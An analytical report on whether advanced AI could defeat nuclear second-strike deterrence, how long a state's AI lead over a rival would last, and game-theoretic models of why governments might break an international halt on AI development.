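A state could win every battle and break into every network it attacked, and still be unable to dictate terms to a rival with second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return. As long as the rival keeps that capability, it can respond to a threat to its survival by threatening to destroy cities. The stronger state's advantage may be very large, but it isn't fully decisive.

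In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, say the United States has little power to make Russia or North Korea give up something they care about enough, despite its economic advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic weight of North Korea. James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares a conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

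AI could overcome nuclear deterrence by helping a state destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, block the orders to launch them, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Any of RAND's wonder weapons would have to do at least one of these things to be decisive against Russia or China. Fearon can think of only one other possibility, an AI that controls the minds of the people who would fire the weapons, and he considers it fanciful.

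### Fearon's argument

Fearon argues that no AI, from today's models to superintelligence, is likely to make a disarming strike reliable.

To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, bombers that may be in the air and weapons in hidden stores, then destroy them all before anyone could launch. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing even one could ruin the attack.

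Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, which happens once and depends on thousands of uncertain steps. By contrast, the people who run an air traffic system can improve it by watching it fail in small ways every day. An AI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would rest on assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check. So even if the strike would have worked, the AI might be unable to show this beforehand. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI knows with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and the president would have to risk the country on that claim.

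The defender can also make the attacker's job harder at little cost by building decoys, hanging netting over roads and moving its launchers at random, in ways no AI can predict. Edward Geist of RAND thinks the difficulty of combining many sensor reports rules out a disarming strike, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on his being right.

Fearon argues that a cyberattack on the command network would disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Nuclear states can cut these systems off from other networks more strictly than they do now, and protect radio messages with printed tables of random codes. An attacker can't safely test its malware on the real network, because the test could look like the start of a war. Cutting off headquarters' communications might not prevent retaliation either.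 British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may order the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

Missile defence has similar problems. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If it fired four at each warhead, and each shot's success was independent, it would stop a given warhead about 96% of the time but run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. A defender can't test a much larger system against a real attack, and the attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range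 nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities along drug-trafficking routes.

Most of these points show that an attacker couldn't be confident of success, not that an attack would fail. That uncertainty should deter a cautious leader in peacetime. It is less reassuring in a crisis, when a leader who expects the other side to strike first might accept worse odds. Fearon regards this as the more likely danger, and recommends making second-strike forces better able to survive an attack.

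### How reliable a strike would have to be

Suppose the enemy has 100 warheads and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average one warhead survives. The chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attack fails to disarm the enemy almost two times out of three. For a 90% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

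Real failures wouldn't be independent, because a new kind of decoy, for example, might fool every sensor at once. Suppose an attack destroys all 100 warheads 99% of the time and none of them the other 1%. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of complete success is now 99%, and failure means retaliation from the entire arsenal. The attacker can't test the attack, so it can't find out which of these situations it is in.

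If each warhead has a 1% chance of surviving a first strike, missile defence that stops 90% of the survivors would reduce its chance of getting through to 0.1%.

| Enemy warheads | Chance that none gets through, strike alone | With a defence that stops 90% of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 55% |

China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025. Even this very optimistic combination would fail almost half the time against an arsenal of that size, and a worried state can build more warheads.

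A state might not insist on complete success, though. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear strategists over whether partial success would be worth having. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be pointless, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed the opposite view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, an AI that improved a first strike without perfecting it could still make American threats more credible. But a leader would have to be willing to lose those two cities, and few of the gains from breaking a halt would be worth that.

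### Faster science and the submarine

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find, which makes them a good test of what faster research could do. Pruet and colleagues warned that a submarine could be obsolete before its first deployment if AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years ahead of what the Navy would have expected at the end of that submarine's life.

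One possible way to find submarines is to detect the slight magnetic disturbances their metal hulls create. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are extremely sensitive to such disturbances, but they would be much more practical at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that do, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough.

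Experts disagree about whether submarines will be able to stay hidden. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the main technologies that might expose them (quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI) and concluded that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Sanchez found that only the use of AI to interpret passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, would help, and only gradually. By contrast, according to an article from City St George's, a London university, submarines "will no longer move unseen". Sanchez's study is more thorough, but it doesn't settle what would happen if research sped up tenfold, so that two decades of ordinary progress took two years. Its conclusion would still hold if the main obstacle is physics, and part of it is, since seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves, but it might not hold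 if researchers just need more time to solve the problem.

Destroying a submarine also takes more than detecting it. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes a sequence of searching, detecting, identifying and continuously tracking, in which the defender can add uncertainty at every stage. Suppose a satellite spots a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour, and a missile takes 30 minutes to reach it. By then the submarine could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of about 79 square kilometres. If the attacker waits a day for the rest of the attack to be ready, the radius grows to 240 kilometres. The attacker therefore has to follow every submarine without a break, keep a weapon close to each, and destroy them all at the same moment as the silos, trucks and bombers.

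Many of the same technologies would help the defender sooner than the attacker. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can threaten anyone who comes looking. Stefanick points out that sensors are easier to install and maintain there than in a distant ocean, so a country could use better sensors to protect its own submarines before its enemy could use them to hunt. American submarines, by contrast, have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. Stefanick expects all three fleets to remain reliable for at least 20 years, although that forecast too assumes that nothing speeds up research as much as Pruet and colleagues imagine.

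How much time a rival has to respond depends on the kind of breakthrough. If finding submarines takes a fleet of underwater drones and a new network of satellites, the rival will notice the buildup and can build more mobile launchers or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a suggestion from his colleague Andrew Lim that countries could move missile submarines into deep lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines can't follow. But if the breakthrough is software that finds submarines in data the leader already collects, the rival might not know anything had changed. This is also the kind of advance that a country secretly violating a halt could most plausibly make, because it requires computer chips and doesn't require shipyards.

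From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks the American lead was never large enough for a disarming strike. So a temporary lead in finding submarines isn't enough if the enemy's other weapons remain, and an attacker would need several such leads at once.

### If AI made the hardware cheap

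In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) explains how a state might get several leads at once. He argues that cost has protected nuclear arsenals, because a state trying to neutralise an arsenal has to spend much more than the state maintaining it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the state building interceptors will fall behind. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, that state could build more interceptors than its rival could build missiles.

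His scenario is set in the mid-2030s and requires only AI that can do most office work and programming, not superintelligence. A country with a large enough lead would use it to build radar satellites that look for submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. It would then attack without warning in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and the mobile launchers are in their garages. Attacking then would avoid much of the problem of finding hidden weapons, which is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the whole arsenal would be on alert.

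The cost estimate is less convincing. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 31–51% of their money on producing what they sell and the rest on research, sales and administration. If AI made everything except production free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by roughly 70–80%, even though they include materials and physical labour. Pimpale replies that many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That may be true of many space components, but launching 100,000 interceptors would still take a lot of rockets.

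Pimpale estimates that the plan would also take two to five years after a country had gained a sufficient lead in AI. A state that broke a halt would have to stay well ahead throughout, while it deployed large amounts of hardware overhead. Its rival could respond in weeks by moving its launchers out of their garages and sending more submarines to sea. Pimpale suggests disguising weapons in orbit as something else, such as a data centre. Even so, a spy could expose the plan, and the attacker would benefit from surprise only if it went through with a nuclear war. If it instead revealed its forces and demanded surrender, the rival would have time to find countermeasures. Pimpale thinks the leading state could still win because it would invent faster, but that again depends on the size of its lead.

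### What a monopoly would be worth

The closest precedent for a state that nobody could retaliate against is the United States from 1945 until the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, when it was the only country with the bomb. It didn't attack the Soviet Union in that period. Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and didn't want to start another war. The bomb also did little to stop Soviet expansion. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and when Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin a few months later, the United States responded with an airlift.

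This is weak evidence about an AI monopoly, because the American advantage was smaller than it sounds. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. American leaders therefore had practical as well as moral reasons for restraint. Their restraint after 1949 is stronger evidence. A country with a few bombs doesn't yet have a reliable second strike. Pimpale notes that the United States had a brief period of nuclear primacy in the 1950s, when it might have destroyed the Soviet arsenal without suffering serious retaliation, but it didn't try to do so.

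The case for a permanent AI advantage depends on the leader using its lead to stop rivals from catching up. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not use force to do this. Another leader might choose differently, especially if AI let it stop a rival's programme without killing anyone.

A state could also use a monopoly to make threats. Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make them act against their will, such as by giving up territory. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 compellent threats backed by military force between 1918 and 2001. They found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other states. They argue that nuclear weapons are not useful for conquest, and that using them as punishment would harm a state's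 own interests too much for the threat to be convincing.

*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book that followed, reports that nuclear states got their way in 20% of their attempts and other states in 32%. Against targets without nuclear weapons, nuclear states succeeded only 16% of the time. The samples are small. The nuclear states' 20% represents 10 successes in about 50 attempts, and six more would have matched the other states' rate. The figures count against the idea that a nuclear monopoly lets a state demand whatever it likes, but they don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

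Critics doubt that success rates can measure the power to coerce. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and targets accept half the demands of each kind. Both groups have the same success rate, but strong states gain an average of 45% of what is in dispute and weak states only 15%. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book, Kyle Beardsley adds that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could also distort the comparison.

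Matthew Kroenig found instead that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a crisis. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, compares his article with Sechser and Fuhrmann's, which appeared in the same journal issue. Kroenig writes on Duck of Minerva that his result holds even when he looks only at nuclear-armed states. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right.

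*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, by Downes and Glaser, draws the most useful distinction for AI, between threats the target could anticipate and threats that come as a surprise. States usually know how strong their opponent is before a crisis begins, and those that expect to lose tend to stay out. The crises that do happen are therefore between well-matched sides, and comparing their arsenals won't predict who wins. But the target of a surprise threat has had no chance to stay out, so a large advantage should help the state making the threat. An earlier draft of the paper (Downes and Glaser 2024) found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30% of the time.

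A secret AI breakthrough would produce the second kind of crisis, so the historical success rates may understate what a defector could gain. Threats to use AI might also be easier to believe than nuclear threats, because a state could shut down a port with a cyberattack or seize an island with drones without killing a million people. But the state would have to reveal something about what its AI could do to convince its target, and the target could then start working on a defence.

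### Gains that deterrence leaves open

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A state with much better AI could use it against any country without them, and the main limit would be whether a nuclear ally would defend that country. Fearon accepts this, and also thinks AI could help a state take territory that a nuclear rival doesn't consider vital. He mentions Azerbaijan, which used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

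Taiwan is the most important case. It has no nuclear weapons, and it isn't clear how much nuclear risk the United States would accept to defend it. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. He also considers an AI that could remove enemy malware from its owner's networks while shutting down the enemy's communications. Such an AI could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least briefly, though he doesn't know whether it is realistic.

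Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground or water, where better sensors can find them. A state that broke a halt would hope to fight before its rival caught up. Its leaders might reasonably conclude that AI would never let them disarm the United States or China, and still think a year's lead was worth having for a war over Taiwan.

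## How long a lead over a rival would last

Recent measurements suggest that American companies are less than a year ahead of their Chinese rivals. Those measurements come from an open market, where the follower can copy much of what the leader does. A state that broke a halt in secret would give its rival much less to copy.

### The measured lag

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, because most of the best open models are now Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

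Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its Epoch Capabilities Index to compare open and closed models for every day from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only the cyberattack abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April on a wider set of abilities.

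*How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team behind the WeirdML coding benchmark, measures how long open models took to reach each score a closed model had already reached on 17 benchmarks. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares Chinese and American models directly.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
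| UK AISI | Two Chinese models and closed models, cyberattack | 4 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and the American frontier | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

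Epoch's figure is low partly because its test is lenient. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model had to score higher than the closed one, the lag would be six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

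Private benchmarks, whose questions are not published, show open models lagging further behind than public ones do. The WeirdML team suspects that developers of open models train towards the public tests, and speculates that the gap on real work is larger still. But some of the difference may be measurement error, because private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and those companies sometimes run them badly.

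The evidence on whether the lag is growing is mixed. The WeirdML team finds that it has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In cyberattack it seems to have shrunk. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

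All these figures describe gaps that a follower has already closed, so they can't show how long it will take to match today's best model, which is what a government considering defection would want to know. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still significantly below the latest frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If openly available models match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, as Britain's NCSC expects, they will have done so four to sixteen months after its release.

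Chinese state media describe a much smaller gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives a similar figure of 2.7% for March 2026, based on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. A percentage difference between these scores means little because the scale has no natural zero. A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which is weak evidence of how the two would compare at breaking into a network.

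### How AI knowledge spreads

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, who writes for West Point's Modern War Institute, compares AI with the atomic bomb. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have the bomb, because the materials are scarce and governments can control them. AI also needs hardware, but companies around the world sell the chips it runs on. AI methods also spread in unusual detail, through research papers, technical reports, open models and researchers who change jobs. DeepSeek built R1 with techniques from Western research, and within months other Chinese companies were building on R1.

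Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company that sells access to its model can make this harder, but it can't stop sending answers to its customers. Heffernan reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. This is a secondhand account of an uncertain estimate, and some of the effect attributed to distillation may come from published research and hiring.

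Copying also reduces the computing power needed to catch up. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as was used to train Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

A secret project would publish no papers, release no models and sell no access, which would close the channels through which most copying probably happens. If the Institute for Progress is right, ending distillation alone would roughly double the lead. The rival could still recruit people who had worked on the project, or steal the model. Theft is the fastest channel, because copying the finished files would close the whole gap at once if the rival had enough chips to run the model.

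The measured lags may therefore understate the lead a secret project would have. They may even understate the leads of today's top companies, which, as Epoch AI points out, don't always release their best models. But a secret project would have fewer chips than an open one and no new research from others to learn from, so it would probably advance more slowly.

### Chips and export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can now buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips, and that it is "probably many years behind". His estimate deserves some caution because he is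 defending his government's policy.

Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which had bought advanced chips. This appeared to be legal (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already have the chips may need permission too.

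The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them could reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks. They would need about seven years to train a model on the scale Epoch estimates for GPT-5. The rule could therefore slow a Chinese company trying to reach the frontier, but it wouldn't keep the company below the MIRI draft's limit.

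The rule is too recent to have affected the measured lags. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months. The gap could also turn out smaller if China's own chips improve or smugglers get around the rule. China has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity, as Dotterrer points out, so a power shortage is less likely to hold it back once it has the chips.

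### Catching a leader that has stopped

Gan models how long a follower would take to reach a leader that halts. Each month, the follower advances by

own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

where the second part represents everything it learns from the leader and shrinks as the gap closes.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and copying closes 13% of the remaining gap each month. This copying rate is higher than Gan's because this version leaves out the growth of the follower's own research. At first the follower gains 16.4 points a month, so at that rate it is about six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower closes about two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in another six.

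How long a lead would last matters to a country considering a pause on its own. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argues that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. In Gan's example, the leader is six months ahead but could stop completely for 12 months before the follower caught up.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's calculation, though. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then worked out how much copying would make them consistent. Copying would have to supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario rather than estimates of what any country can do.

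The model is more useful for showing what would change the catch-up time:

| Change to the follower | Months to reach a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Copying is half as fast | 14.9 |
| It copies nothing, but has as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 |

The last result is shorter than the six-month lag because computing power keeps growing, so the follower makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had at the time.

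Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so slowing a follower by 25% would require cutting its computing power by about 44%. In the model, halving the rate of copying delays the follower more than that cut does. The same assumption suggests that 12 months may be too long. If China has one-sixteenth of America's computing power, its own research should run at about a quarter of the American speed, roughly twice what Gan's main case assumes. In the reported case closest to this, the follower catches up in 9.1 months.

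Catch-up time also shrinks during a halt. If both countries stop training but keep installing chips, a follower that defects at the start needs 12 months to reach the frozen leader, one that defects after a year needs 8.6, and one that defects after two years needs 5.7. The longer the halt lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, and the more inspections it needs to deter cheating. With the payoffs and inspection costs that Gan chose, both countries would be willing to pay for enough inspections only until about month 19. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to about month 32, still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. These dates depend heavily on Gan's choices, but the time to respond would shrink in any halt that let chips accumulate, unless something else slowed the cheater down.

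A follower that overtook a halted leader might not stay ahead. In Gan's main case, if the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause and the leader restarts only at the end, the leader still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, less than four months after restarting. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research is much slower than the leader's. It would have to use its temporary advantage before the leader overtook it again.

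### Catching a defector that keeps moving

If the leader defects, it keeps advancing while the rival tries to catch up. In Gan's model, a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. The gap settles at a level where the follower learns just enough from the leader to keep pace.

In the illustration above, a leader that advances by 16.4 points a month stays 100 points ahead. If it doubled its speed while copying continued at the same rate, the gap would grow and level off at about 226 points. But if the leader worked in secret, leaving the rival nothing to copy, the gap would keep growing for as long as the leader was faster. A rival that complied with a halt wouldn't even have its own research to reduce the gap. After it discovered the defection, it would have to get more chips, steal the model, or force the defector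 to stop.

How fast the gap grows depends on how many chips the defector has. The AI Futures Project thinks a country could hide 1.5% of its chips. If the speed of progress scales with the square root of the number of chips, as Gan assumes, a project using those hidden chips would move at about 12% of the speed the country could reach with all its chips. In a year, it would make about six weeks of ordinary progress. That is a very small lead unless AI speeds up AI research or the project finds much better training methods.

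### From a lead in models to a lead in the field

A lead in AI models becomes a military lead only as forces start using the models. Armies usually equip a few units at a time, although the simple formula at the start of this discussion assumed that fielding finishes on a single day.

In an invented example, one state is six months ahead of its rival, and each needs 24 months to field its model at a steady rate. After six months the leader has equipped 25% of its force and the rival is just starting. The leader then stays 25 percentage points ahead until month 24, when its whole force is equipped, and the rival catches up at month 30. If each could field its model in one month, the leader would have its whole force equipped after month 1, and the rival would have no equipped units for the next five months.

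| Leader's lead in models | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Leader's largest margin | When the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | 25% of its force | month 30 |
| 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 100% of its force | month 7 |
| 12 months | 24 months | 24 months | 50% of its force | month 36 |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 25% of its force | month 12 |

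In the first two rows, the margin multiplied by the time it lasts is equivalent to having the whole force ahead for six months. Slow adoption therefore spreads the advantage more thinly as well as delaying it. This matters a lot to a state that wants to win quickly, because five months with the whole force ahead might be enough for a surprise attack, whereas a year and a half with a quarter of the force ahead probably wouldn't be. However, the example treats every unit as equally important, and a state could first equip the units it needed most.

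A rival can cancel the lead by adopting faster. In the last row, the rival gets the model six months late but overtakes the leader after a year, because it equips its units twice as fast. This is why Dotterrer thinks speed of adoption will decide who has the advantage. He expects this to favour China in some respects, because China has built institutions to move commercial technology into its armed forces quickly. The Pentagon now wants to integrate commercial models within thirty days of public release. That target is close to the one-month case for software that people already use, but the barriers to adoption make it unrealistic for a whole army.

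The rival can also respond without building an equally capable model. If it finds a cheap defence after four months, a leader that needs 24 months to field its model will have equipped only 17% of its force, while one that needs a month will have held an advantage across its whole force for three months.

Fielding also affects how long a secret defector's lead lasts, because equipping a whole army would probably reveal the secret. If the rival found out on the day fielding began and took 12 months to catch up, and each side needed 24 months to field its model, the defector would have equipped only half its army when the rival started equipping its own. Its lead would not grow after that. But a small cyber unit could start using the model without telling the rest of the army, and the rival might not know that it was behind.

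## Whether believed or real advantage drives defection

A government deciding whether to break a halt can only estimate how large the advantage would be, based on what its advisers, its spies and AI companies have told it. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that how soon AGI arrives, and what it does to the balance of power, matter less for peace than what leaders believe about those things. The volume's editors write that a leader who fears a rival is about to achieve a disarming first strike might attack, even if such a strike is a technical fantasy.

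Mueller is mainly concerned with preventive attack, using force to weaken a rival before it grows stronger, for example by bombing its data centres. The AI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and they decided that force would work without unacceptable losses. Both depend on what leaders believe. Mueller points to Japan in 1941 as a desperate state that started a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively.

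*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) finds that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect the gains from AGI to be decisive, rapid and lasting. If a leader thinks the gains will take twenty years to arrive, there is no hurry to attack, and if they will last only a few months, a war to prevent them may not be worth fighting. The paper rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms, and finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

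A belief in AI's military advantage that is too weak to justify starting a war could still be strong enough to justify breaking a halt, because a secret training run costs much less, kills nobody and can be stopped at any time. If states are most likely to fight when they have a monopoly to protect, a state that defected successfully would become more dangerous, which gives its rivals another reason to fear defection.

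### The prize in formal models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between developing AGI carefully and accelerating at the expense of safety. One country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

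(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is how much a country gains by accelerating while its rival is careful, before counting the danger. If this gain is smaller than *c*, the countries are in a coordination game instead. Each then prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be careful, but otherwise still prefers to accelerate.

Suppose *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 10. If being first is worth 50 more than being second, the left side is 15, and both countries accelerate. If being first is worth only 20 more, the left side is 6, and both could be careful.

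Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries agree about the benefits and risks, and leave differing perceptions to future work. But by the same arithmetic, one government's mistake is enough to start a race. Suppose the true difference is 20, and one government knows this but the other believes it is 50. The mistaken government accelerates whatever its rival does. Once the better-informed government realises this, it does better by accelerating too.

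A government that thinks AGI is imminent is also much harder to persuade to wait. In another version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI, and they earn smaller returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose accelerating has a net benefit of 5. For caution to be the better choice, it then has to earn about 0.6 more per round than accelerating if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 5 more if the chance is 50%.

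Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look more directly at a halt, because states in their model choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The value of the prize, which they call the winner's advantage (*W*), ranges from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. In the model, if a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. They measure the harm from catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

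If the two states are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the formula in the paper's appendix works out so that neither gains by breaking a mutual pause when

cost of catastrophe ≥ 2.6 × *W* − 1

A smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If the winner takes everything, leaders will keep the pause only if they think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the prize, *W*, is 0.7, a harm of about 0.8 on the same scale is enough. Leaders who put the harm at 1 would therefore break the pause in the first case and keep it in the second.

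The state that is behind has more reason to break the pause. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the winner takes everything, the follower keeps to the pause only if it rates the harm from a catastrophe at 2.8 or more. For the leader, 0.4 is enough, because it would probably win anyway. Overestimating the prize is therefore especially dangerous in the state that is behind.

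Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on the costs they perceive rather than the real ones. They argue that perceived danger is rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But this evidence doesn't cover the advantage that leaders expect from winning. In the case above, each 0.1 increase in that perceived advantage cancels out a 0.26 increase in the perceived cost of catastrophe. An impressive new model could raise both estimates at once, since AI powerful enough to escape control also looks powerful enough to win wars.

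The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Nobody can measure how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely, so the thresholds are useful for comparing situations but not for predicting what a government will do. Both models also assume that someone wins even if both states hold back, so they describe a slower, safer race better than a decades-long halt.

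Root (2026) is less optimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's models, wonder weapons, repeated interaction and the option of striking first each make competition worse, although shared risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, repeated interaction can instead help, because countries can punish cheating later. Two governments may therefore not learn to trust each other just by continuing to deal with each other.

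### How much belief is enough

Suppose a decisive edge is worth 100 to a government, and the downsides of defecting amount to 15, including the money spent, the chance of being caught and the risk of losing control of the AI. Whatever the true chance that defection would produce the edge, a government that puts it at 5% sees an expected benefit of only 5 and complies, while one that puts it at 30% sees an expected benefit of 30 and defects.

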